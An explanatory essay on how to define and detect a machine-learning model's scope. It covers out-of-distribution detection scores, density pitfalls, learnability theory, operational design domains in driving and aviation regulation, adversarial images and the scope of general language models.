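A program can reject some inputs that are out of scope, such as chest X-rays sent to a digit classifier. But it can't find the boundary of a scope from the training data alone, because the same training images fit several scopes. Existing methods rely on other signals, such as the classifier's confidence or the probability of the image. Setting a threshold on one of these signals creates a boundary that may be far from the boundary of the scope.

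### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and compare it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $s(x) \ge \lambda$, the program keeps the classifier's answer. Otherwise it rejects the input, for example by sending it to a clerk. Engineers often set $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary test images. If one image in 1,000 is out of scope, such a detector wrongly rejects about 50 ordinary images for every out-of-scope image it receives.

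Researchers usually report how well a detector separates two datasets as its AUROC, the chance that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s(X_{\text{in}}) > s(X_{\text{out}})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(X_{\text{in}}) = s(X_{\text{out}})].$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The simplest common score is the **maximum softmax probability**, the probability that the classifier assigns to its favourite class. If $z_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, then

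$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose the digit classifier produces these class scores for a letter B and for a European 1 with a long upstroke:

| Input | Class scores | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Letter B | 9 for "8", 4 for "3", 0 for the rest | 99.2% |
| European 1 | 5 for "1", 5 for "7", 0 for the rest | 48.7% |

With a threshold of 90%, the program accepts the letter and reports an 8, but it rejects the 1, which is in scope.

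Another common score uses the network's features, the list of numbers $e(x)$ from its last hidden layer. It measures the **Mahalanobis distance** from these features to the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (e(x) - \mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x) - \mu_c)^\top.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within a class, so a difference counts for more in a feature that rarely varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, a difference of 2 adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ in the first and $4^2 = 16$ in the second. (Strictly, the formula gives the squared distance. The minus sign makes distant inputs score low.)

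### What the scores measure

Feature distances measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and confidence scores measure how sure the classifier is about which of its labels to assign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

To show the difference, they trained a network to classify three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy. They then gave it photographs of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

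Confidence scores also fail because they can be low for in-scope inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right and the classifier's confidence is justifiably low. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to distinguish these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

The maximum softmax probability is better suited to finding the classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores and found that simple probability-based ones were the best at this. The maximum softmax probability therefore tracks the boundary of the correct set, the inputs a particular model gets right, more closely than the boundary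 of the scope.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the failure a better score could fix. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates in-distribution features from out-of-distribution ones. The oracle learned from out-of-distribution examples, which a real detector doesn't have, but it still couldn't fully separate the harder datasets from the in-distribution data. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, because the two groups have indistinguishable features.

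"Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would capture. But the oracle had an unrealistic advantage, so its errors are still a bad sign for ordinary detectors.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues found that irrelevant features also impair detection. They compressed the features into 32 to 256 combinations, choosing the number that worked best for each out-of-distribution dataset. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the combinations that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of wildlife, so choosing the right features requires knowing what kind of out-of-distribution input to expect.

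### Larger models and training on outliers

Larger models trained on more data detect new classes better, since they learn more features and some of these happen to separate new classes from old ones. Li and colleagues set the threshold of a maximum-softmax detector to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs. At that threshold, the detector also accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images when it used ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% when it used ViT-G/14, a very large one trained on internet-scale data. Even with ViT-G/14's features, the oracle's error was over 5%.

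More examples of the known classes may not help at all. One popular method trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues point out that with enough training data, the networks converge on the same classification rule, so they may all classify an out-of-scope input, such as a dog, as a truck.

Another remedy, **outlier exposure**, adds out-of-scope inputs to the training set and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this improved detection on most datasets of unseen classes, though not on MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of the same objects from other collections. Those pictures are in scope if the task is to name the objects, so the network generalised worse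 within its scope.

Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness, because what the network rejects can depend on which examples researchers choose for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

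Faulty tests explain some of the poor detection results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included a class from the training set among its "out-of-distribution" images. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But even in sound benchmarks, new classes from the same domain as the training data remain hard to detect. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), one detector accepted only 1% of images from unrelated domains but 81% of images from held-out classes in the same domain. A similar detector for a digit classifier would reject X-rays but accept handwritten letters.

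Choosing a detector in advance is also hard. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently, and found that a version's classification accuracy did not reliably predict how well it detected out-of-scope inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the geometry of a network's features to predict which detectors would work well. Their predictions worked well between two similar kinds of image network, but on 47 ImageNet models they did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length.

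### Why probability density fails

A detector can use a generative model instead of the classifier. The model learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the training images, and the detector rejects images where this density is low. However, density is a poor guide to where samples fall when there are many dimensions.

Take a standard Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel of the digit classifier's images. Every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is

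$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-5000}\, e^{-\|x\|^2/2},$$

which is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 10,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1. The sum is therefore about 10,000, give or take 141, and the distance is about 100, give or take 0.7. The density at the origin is $e^{5000}$, or about $10^{2171}$, times the density at radius 100, yet practically no sample will ever fall near the origin. There is so much more space at radius 100 that it more than makes up for the lower density.

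A density detector would accept the origin before any real sample, as ranking by probability put the all-black image first in the previous section. The same thing happens with real images. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and used its density to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.105, so the model gave the house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 image in about nine out of ten pairs.

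In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue that ordinary probability is enough to explain this, without an explanation specific to neural networks. If out-of-distribution inputs have roughly the same average as the training data but vary less, they sit near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high.

Density also depends on how a file stores the images. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its density is the same everywhere. If we store the square of the brightness instead, the density at a stored value of $y$ becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is highest for dark pixels. This changes how the same images rank by density.

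Even in fixed coordinates, the density may reflect distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would rate every dog as further out of distribution than any cat, although both are in scope for a classifier of cats and dogs.

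### Comparing two distributions

Zhang and Wischik's remedy is to compare the density of the training data with the density of the outsiders, using the **likelihood ratio**

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test lets through fewer outsiders for a given rate of false alarms.

An example from Li and colleagues shows why it matters to compare an input's likelihood under both distributions. The in-distribution inputs are drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and the out-of-distribution inputs from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the in-distribution data ranks numbers by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. The ratio of the in-distribution likelihood to the out-of-distribution likelihood is $e^{2-2x}$, so the best ranking treats larger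 numbers as more likely to be out-of-distribution, which gives an AUROC of about 0.921. A badly wrong density model, centred far to the left of the data, produces almost the same ranking as the likelihood ratio, so it detects out-of-distribution inputs better than the perfect model does.

The distribution $p_{\text{out}}$ is usually unknown, so people need a substitute for it. Zhang and Wischik show that many existing corrections to density amount to choosing one. A constant substitute gives back plain density. Another is a large collection of miscellaneous photographs, and a third assigns higher probability to images that compress into smaller files. Bomatter and colleagues tested the compression method. It raised the AUROC for distinguishing a model's training data from images of house numbers from 0.105 to 0.782 when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.179 to 0.077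 when the model was trained on celebrity faces.

A likelihood ratio distinguishes the training data from whatever data people choose to represent out-of-scope inputs. For the digit classifier, letters written with the same pens would be a sensible choice, because the two sets would then differ mainly in shape. But to choose letters, someone has to know already that letters are out of scope and likely to turn up.

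**Typicality** tests do not need a stand-in. They reject an image if its density is unusually high or unusually low for the training data, so they reject the origin of the Gaussian. Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on which property we check. The origin is very unusual in its distance from the centre, which is 0 instead of 100, but the average of its coordinates is ordinary. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is exactly 100 from the centre, but the average of its coordinates is 1, while the averages of real samples are rarely more than 0.04 from 0.

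Bomatter and colleagues combine two tests to detect out-of-distribution images. Their generative model turns random noise into images through reversible steps, so they can run it backwards on any image. If the image is like those in the training set, the resulting numbers should look like independent draws from a bell curve. One test checks the numbers' distribution, and the other checks whether they form a repeating pattern. The table gives the AUROC for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

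| Images to detect | Density | Typicality | Noise tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, average of 19 alterations | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The noise tests are clearly the best of the three at detecting images from a different distribution. But they detect compressed images far more reliably than faces, even though a compressed photograph of a truck is still in scope and faces belong to none of the ten classes. Because the tests detect whether an image is outside the training distribution rather than outside the task's scope, a program that rejected every image they flag would reject many that are in scope.

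### What theory can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any algorithm could learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution examples alone. They call detection learnable if one algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows, for every pair of distributions (one in-distribution, one out-of-distribution) in a given collection.

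They proved that detection is not learnable if the collection includes every pair, because the two distributions can overlap, so that the same input can come from either. Suppose a digit classifier receives zeros and letter Os that look exactly alike. If 10% of the inputs are Os, the best rule is to accept everything, which is wrong 10% of the time. If 90% are Os, the best rule is to reject everything. The training set contains only zeros in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which rule to use.

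Ruling out overlap is not enough either, because the training examples never cover every in-distribution input, and an input missing from them could belong to either region. For detectors based on standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network is sufficient. Digital images meet this condition. The digit classifier, for example, has $256^{10{,}000}$ possible inputs, which is a huge but finite number.

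That helps little in practice. One algorithm that satisfies the definition accepts an image only if it is identical to a training image. It never accepts an out-of-scope image, and with enough examples it would hardly ever reject a digit. But a single scan of a seven has more than $10^{3{,}010}$ near-copies, so nobody could collect enough examples.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the impossibility results to AUROC, so these results do not depend on choosing a threshold. They conclude that people should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

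Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Under **uniform** learnability, a single number of examples, fixed in advance for a given accuracy, must be enough for every pair of distributions. **Non-uniform** learnability lets the number depend on the pair, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector. Their main results are below. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce.

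| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports don't overlap | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution support also has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one distribution has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on width |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
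| No overlap, and the in-distribution support is convex with a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

They show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are out of scope, if the only assumption is that in-scope and out-of-scope inputs don't overlap. When half the inputs are out of scope, this bound is 25%.

When the supports are more than $\tau$ apart, the algorithm accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example. No out-of-distribution input can be that close, and the accepted region grows to cover almost all in-distribution inputs as training examples are added. For a convex support, the algorithm accepts any input inside the convex hull of the training examples.

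Neither assumption fits the digit classifier well. We can turn an 8 into a B in steps that each change one pixel by one brightness level, so there is no wide gap between digits and letters. The scope isn't convex either, because the grey blur from averaging all the training digits is not a digit. On CIFAR-10, the convex hull algorithm would reject all 10,000 test photographs, since they all lie outside the hull.

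Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties that the worst cases in the theorems lack. This is plausible, but the guarantees are still about the distribution that supplied the examples. If that distribution contains only digits written in pen, an algorithm that accepts inputs within $\tau$ of the examples will reject any chalk digit more than $\tau$ away, even though people want the program to read it.

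### Looking for a runway inside the network

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, instead check whether a network has found the features its task requires. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring the network's internal representation, and they wanted a way to do this.

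The network divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues looked for 512 patterns, which they call atoms, such that a weighted sum of at most eight of them approximates the description of any patch. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to haze or the colours of a particular simulator.

They told these apart automatically by using pictures from two simulators and two providers of satellite images. An atom that appears about equally often in all four sources probably reflects the runway or its surroundings, so they call it contentful. One that appears mainly in some sources probably reflects their style. They split the atoms at the median, so half are contentful by definition. The network's output depended mostly on this half, which accounted for 82% of the total weight.

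They call an input **out-of-model-scope** if the network's representation of it lacks the contentful features that its output relies on. Their detector looks at which atoms are present in a summary of the whole picture. With $a_j = 1$ if atom $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, it estimates the probability that the picture is acceptable as

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{512} \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0, \quad \beta_j \ge 0,$$

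where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because $b$ can't be positive, the detector never accepts a picture in which it finds no relevant atoms, at any threshold above 50%. Because no $\beta_j$ can be negative, finding another atom can only make acceptance more likely. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero. With 34 of the 512 atoms left, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those atoms were contentful.

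This checks the scope more directly than the other scores do, because an unfamiliar sky or camera shouldn't matter as long as the network finds the runway. The detector also uses few enough atoms that an inspector can look at each one.

The test was artificial, however. To make images that the detector should reject, Valentin and colleagues cropped the same images so that all four runway corners were outside the frame. They fitted the detector on 70% of these crops and tested it on the rest, so it was fitted on the same kind of image it had to reject. A motorway or a taxiway that resembles a runway would be a harder test. They also don't compare the detector with a simpler score, such as Mahalanobis distance, on the same crops, so the advantage of using atoms is unclear. As they acknowledge, if all four sources share an accidental property, such as clear skies, the method would wrongly treat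 it as content.

Despite the name, whether a picture is "out-of-model-scope" depends on what the network finds in it. If fog keeps the network from finding a runway's markings, the detector should reject the picture, and the warning would be useful to a pilot. But if the system is meant to land aircraft in fog, the picture is in scope and the network has failed to handle it.

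## Who decides a model's scope, and how is it written down?

A model's developer usually decides its scope and writes it down as a list of conditions of use. Customers and regulators can object to the list, and some write their own lists and look for products that satisfy them. The most detailed rules for writing such lists come from driving and aviation, where it can be dangerous to keep relying on a model after conditions change.

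### Operational design domains

Engineers call the scope of a self-driving system its **operational design domain** (ODD). SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes an ODD as the conditions a system's makers designed it for, such as the place, type of road, weather and time of day. One example is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a lorry that collects parts from a sea port and takes them by a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

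When a Level 3 system leaves its ODD, it prompts a person to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to stop safely by itself. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere, so its ODD is unlimited.

ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) is a standard for writing ODDs. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and moving things, including the vehicle itself. The developer has to write an ODD and should compare it with the requirements of local authorities, users and others before putting the system on the road. A city council can also write an ODD, for example to specify the shuttle service it wants to buy.

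ISO distinguishes the ODD, which describes a product, from the **target operational domain**, the conditions that vehicles will meet in the place where somebody wants to use them. If the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, the developer needs other ways to reduce the risk in those conditions.

Two such lists would have helped the Census Bureau. A supplier could have written "digits written by Census staff" as the design domain, and the Bureau could have written "digits written by the public" as the target. A high-school student's 4 would then have been in the target but outside the design domain. The Bureau could have seen this gap before buying anything, and decided whether to ask for a better classifier or send more forms to clerks.

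### A motorway in pixels

ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from an association that develops standards for the car industry, gives the example of a motorway chauffeur that works only on four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. Suppose its makers also limit its speed to 110 km/h. If $w$ is the state of the world around the car, the ODD is the set

$$K = \{\, w : \text{road}(w) = \text{divided motorway},\ \text{lanes}(w) = 4,\ \text{surface}(w) = \text{dry},\ \text{speed}(w) \le 110 \,\}.$$

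Someone with a map, a speedometer and a view of the road could easily check these conditions. But suppose the model receives only a single camera image, $x = c(w)$, where $c$ stands for the camera. To divide the possible images into those in scope and those out of scope, we might put an image in scope if the camera could have taken it while the conditions held:

$$\Omega^{\kappa} = \{\, c(w) : w \in K \,\}.$$

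This doesn't work, because different states of the world can produce the same image. With a one-millisecond exposure, the car moves 3.1 cm during the shot at 110 km/h and 3.9 cm at 140 km/h. The 8 mm difference is too small to see in most of the picture. The same image could therefore come from a car within its ODD or from one that is speeding, and no program could tell which from that image alone.

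Other conditions affect the image but can't be written as a range of pixel values. For example, brightness isn't a reliable way to tell whether a road is wet, because new asphalt looks dark even when dry, and a wet road looks bright if it reflects the sky. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges this problem in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024) and expects developers of computer vision systems to define some conditions by their meaning.

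An image can also be useless even when the conditions are met, for example if there is mud on the lens. EASA therefore suggests also listing properties of the sensor, such as the camera's brightness and contrast and the blur caused by vibration. Even then, Valentin and colleagues point out, an input can be well inside the ODD while the model fails to find the features it needs.

The usual solution is to take measurements with other instruments. If the system receives a speedometer reading, a map position and a rain sensor's output with each image, it can check most of $K$ without interpreting any pixels. This doesn't help the digit classifier, whose scope depends on what the image shows. No instrument measures whether a mark on paper is a handwritten digit, so people have to judge the examples by eye.

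Conditions can also depend on each other. The makers of the motorway chauffeur might allow light rain, but only below 80 km/h. If they listed a maximum speed of 110 km/h and a maximum rainfall separately, the scope would wrongly include driving at 110 km/h in the rain.

### One domain for the aircraft, another for the model

EASA asks developers to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the machine-learning model. Developers have to trace the conditions in the ODD back to those in the operational domain where they correspond, and experts should check whether the list is correct and complete.

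The model's ODD can be narrower than the system's domain. For example, a landing aid might have to work whenever visibility is above 1 km, while its camera model is accurate enough only above 3 km. Its makers could limit the model to visibility above 3 km and use radio signals below that. EASA also allows the model's ODD to be wider than the system's domain in exceptional cases, if this improves the model's performance.

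Developers then collect training and test data to match the ODD. If the ODD includes snow and the training set doesn't, the training set is incomplete. Yousefzadeh and Mollick do the opposite in their abstract, using the training set to define the scope.

EASA does not prescribe a format for these lists. Werner (2025) proposes a table format based on ISO 34503 in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also proposes one.

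In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the guidance that extends it to more autonomous systems, with comments due by 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask early, including where the boundaries of a system's domain are and what people should not use the system for.

### Intended purpose

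Under the EU's AI Act, a system's **intended purpose** is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales material all count as statements of this purpose. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises a driving system for all weather but restricts it to dry roads in the manual.

The Act also covers **reasonably foreseeable misuse**, meaning use outside the intended purpose that people could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. For example, the Act generally treats software for marking handwritten school tests as high-risk. If the instructions require pen but teachers will predictably scan tests written in faint pencil, the provider still has to consider the mistakes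 that could result, even though pencil is outside the intended purpose.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term **intended use**. It judges this by the manufacturer's objective intent, which labels, advertising and the device's design can help show. Under the FDA's current rule, a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use a device for something else doesn't by itself make that an intended use.

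Chemists use a similar-sounding idea, the **applicability domain**, which is the kinds of chemical for which a model's predictions are reliable. In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made a defined applicability domain one of its five principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The applicability domain differs from a task scope in that chemists usually derive it from the training set, for example by taking the range of each measured property, the convex hull of the training chemicals or the distance to the nearest one.

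Suppose a model's training chemicals have molecular weights between 100 and 400, and a regulator needs to know whether a chemical with a weight of 600 is toxic. The chemical is outside the model's applicability domain, so users should distrust the prediction, but it is still part of the regulator's task. An applicability domain is therefore closer to an estimate of the correct set than to a scope.

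Developers of machine-learning models often publish a **model card**, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. One section lists the model's intended uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope. In their example card for a smile detector, they warn against using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged whether each face was smiling, not how the person felt. Both uses could involve the same photographs, so a list of acceptable inputs would not have ruled out emotion detection.

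### Changing the scope after the results

Suppose the motorway chauffeur's first ODD includes rain, and its makers test it on 1,000 drives.

| | Drives | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Rain | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

By removing rain from the ODD, the makers can reduce the failure rate from 4.8% to 1% without changing the car.

Narrowing the scope can be the right decision. According to safety guidance from the University of York, developers may need to add restrictions if they can't show that a vehicle is safe within its original conditions. If the car then refuses to drive itself in the rain, its owners avoid the 20% failure rate there, but they can no longer use the system for a fifth of their drives. If the restriction is only in the documentation and owners keep using the system in the rain, their overall failure rate is still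 4.8%.

A restriction based on test results can also mislead by chance. Suppose a car fails on 5% of drives in each of 20 combinations of road and weather, and its makers test each combination 50 times. The probability of no failures in a given combination is $0.95^{50}$, or about 7.7%, so on average 1.5 of the 20 combinations will show no failures. If the makers restrict the ODD to those, they can report no test failures, but the car will still fail on 5% of future drives.

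Developers can also widen a scope to improve their reported results. Suppose the digit classifier correctly reads 90% of handwritten digits and 99.9% of typed ones. If its developers add typed digits to the scope and give them half the weight, the reported accuracy rises to about 95%, although the classifier is no better at reading handwriting.

Developers should write down the scope, with a date, before testing the model. They can change it later, but they should still report the results for the original scope and test the new one on fresh data. EASA's guidance lets developers refine the operational design domain (ODD) repeatedly until the model meets certain performance requirements. This would be circular if they used the same data to choose the ODD and to test the model, but the guidance also requires independent training, validation and test sets. Developers can therefore use the validation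 set to choose the ODD and keep the test set for the final check.

A date is little use if the scope's wording is vague. In one of SAE International's examples, a car's ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. The car copes with a short stretch of faded lines, then asks the driver to take over when a longer stretch follows. The example doesn't specify how long is too long, and *J3016* leaves the system to determine when such a change requires someone to take over. After a crash on faded lines, the makers and the owner could disagree about whether the car had left its ODD. ISO asks for objective boundaries to avoid such misunderstandings, which for lane lines could mean a maximum distance without visible markings.

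### Are adversarial images in scope?

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains how attackers usually make adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. During training, engineers calculate how changing each network parameter would affect the loss, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. An attacker does the same calculation for each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. The changes can be too small for people to notice, yet the network may confidently give an absurd answer.

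Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose work the essay describes, proposed training a network on the worst image within a small distance $\epsilon$ of each natural one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(X+\delta),\, Y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\delta$ for the attacker's changes. To find a bad $\delta$, the training program repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls it back whenever it gets further than $\epsilon$ from the original.

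According to the essay, this changes the problem statement, since the network now has to classify every image in a ball around each natural image. It generally also takes a larger network, because the boundaries between classes have to avoid entire balls instead of just their centres.

Whether it changes the *scope* depends on how somebody wrote the scope down. If the scope is "unaltered scans of handwritten digits", the altered images are new inputs, and requiring correct answers for them widens it. If the scope is "images of a single handwritten digit", an altered seven that still looks like a seven was in scope all along. But ordinary accuracy gives it practically no weight, because such an image almost never arises by accident. The new requirement then changes how we score the model:

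$$\text{Acc}_{\epsilon}(f) = \sum_{x \in \Omega^{\kappa}} Q(x)\,\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) = t(x)].$$

An image now counts as correct only if every image within $\epsilon$ of it also gets the right answer.

A model can be almost perfect on average and still fail a requirement to be right everywhere in its scope, even when that scope is perfectly clear. In an experiment that the essay also describes, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random points, but the shape of its decision boundary showed that it still misclassified some points on the spheres.

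Choosing $\epsilon$ also involves judging which answers are right. On MNIST, Madry and colleagues' network resisted attacks until the attacker could move an image by a distance of about 4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. By then the attacks were erasing part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 4 or a 7. If the altered image looks like a 4, then 4 is the right answer, but the formula wrongly counts it as an error.

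Guy Gaziv and colleagues found the same problem with photographs. They made adversarial images within a distance of 30 of the originals, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. These images changed what people saw as well as the networks' outputs, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect on people. A ball of radius 30 around a photograph therefore contains images with different right answers, so a developer can't use one label for all of them.

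Whether to require this kind of robustness depends on who will supply the inputs. A museum that digitises old letters has little reason to expect an attack, but a bank that reads cheques has good reason to, because a forger could profit from a misread amount. If the vendor of the bank's model excluded adversarial images only after the first forgery, it would be narrowing the model's scope to hide a failure.

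### Does a general-purpose language model have a scope?

A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Developers train the model on a large part of the public internet and other data, and people use it for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

Defining its scope by its training data is especially difficult. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that such models have several training distributions. Developers first train them on a huge collection of text, then on examples of instructions and responses, and then often on people's preferences between answers. For each stage $k$, an input can count as out-of-distribution if its probability is below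 some threshold:

$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k.$$

A request for code in an unusual format could be familiar to the model from the first training stage but not the second. The model might then know how to write the code but fail to follow the instruction. Outsiders often can't check this, because many developers don't disclose their training data.

Wang and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution overall if it is out-of-distribution for any stage relevant to the task, so their definition needs a task too. They also give examples of inputs that no adjustment to the model's parameters could handle, such as a question about an event that happened after training, if the adjustment data doesn't contain the answer. Such a question is still in scope for a news assistant, and they suggest letting the system look up the answer.

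One way to define a model's task is by **deployment**, meaning each product or service that uses the model. An airline might use a language model to answer questions about bookings, while a software company uses the same model to review code. A question about a booking is then in scope for the airline's assistant but out of scope for the code reviewer. The AI Act partly follows this approach. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, with a provider's duties.

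This works well for the airline but less well for a general assistant, whose deployment is open-ended. A Level 5 car has an unlimited ODD, but its task is still to drive, so people can tell when it has failed. With a general assistant, each user also supplies the task. The developer can list what the assistant should refuse, and can test it on particular uses, such as translating letters or checking tax forms. A claim that the assistant generalises is then a claim about those uses, and the developer should name them.

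Even for a single use, a list of inputs may not be enough, because a request such as "summarise this letter" has thousands of acceptable answers. There is no single $t(x)$ to compare the output with. The scope has to come with a **scoring rule**, $s(x, y)$, which gives a score to each possible answer $y$. Accuracy then becomes an average score:

$$\text{Score}_{\kappa, Q, s}(f) = \sum_{x \in \Omega^{\kappa}} Q(x)\, s(x, f(x)).$$

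The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Suppose two models receive the same 100 factual questions, and one declines to answer when it is unsure. Both rules in the table give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for no answer.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if wrong answers get 0 | Score if wrong answers get −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
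| Model B | 48 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 46 |

Model A is better for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess has no penalty, while Model B is better for a pharmacist's helpline, where a wrong guess could harm someone. Someone who reports only the questions and the winning model leaves out how heavily wrong answers were penalised, which decided the result.

The blogger shash42 makes a more radical proposal in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, which is to stop treating "out of distribution" as a discrete, static concept. Language models respond correctly to misspelt and completely new phrasings, so novelty is a weak indicator of whether an input is too difficult. shash42 would rather ask how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. And whenever models gain a capability, people want to use them for new problems, so any fixed list of uses soon goes out of date.

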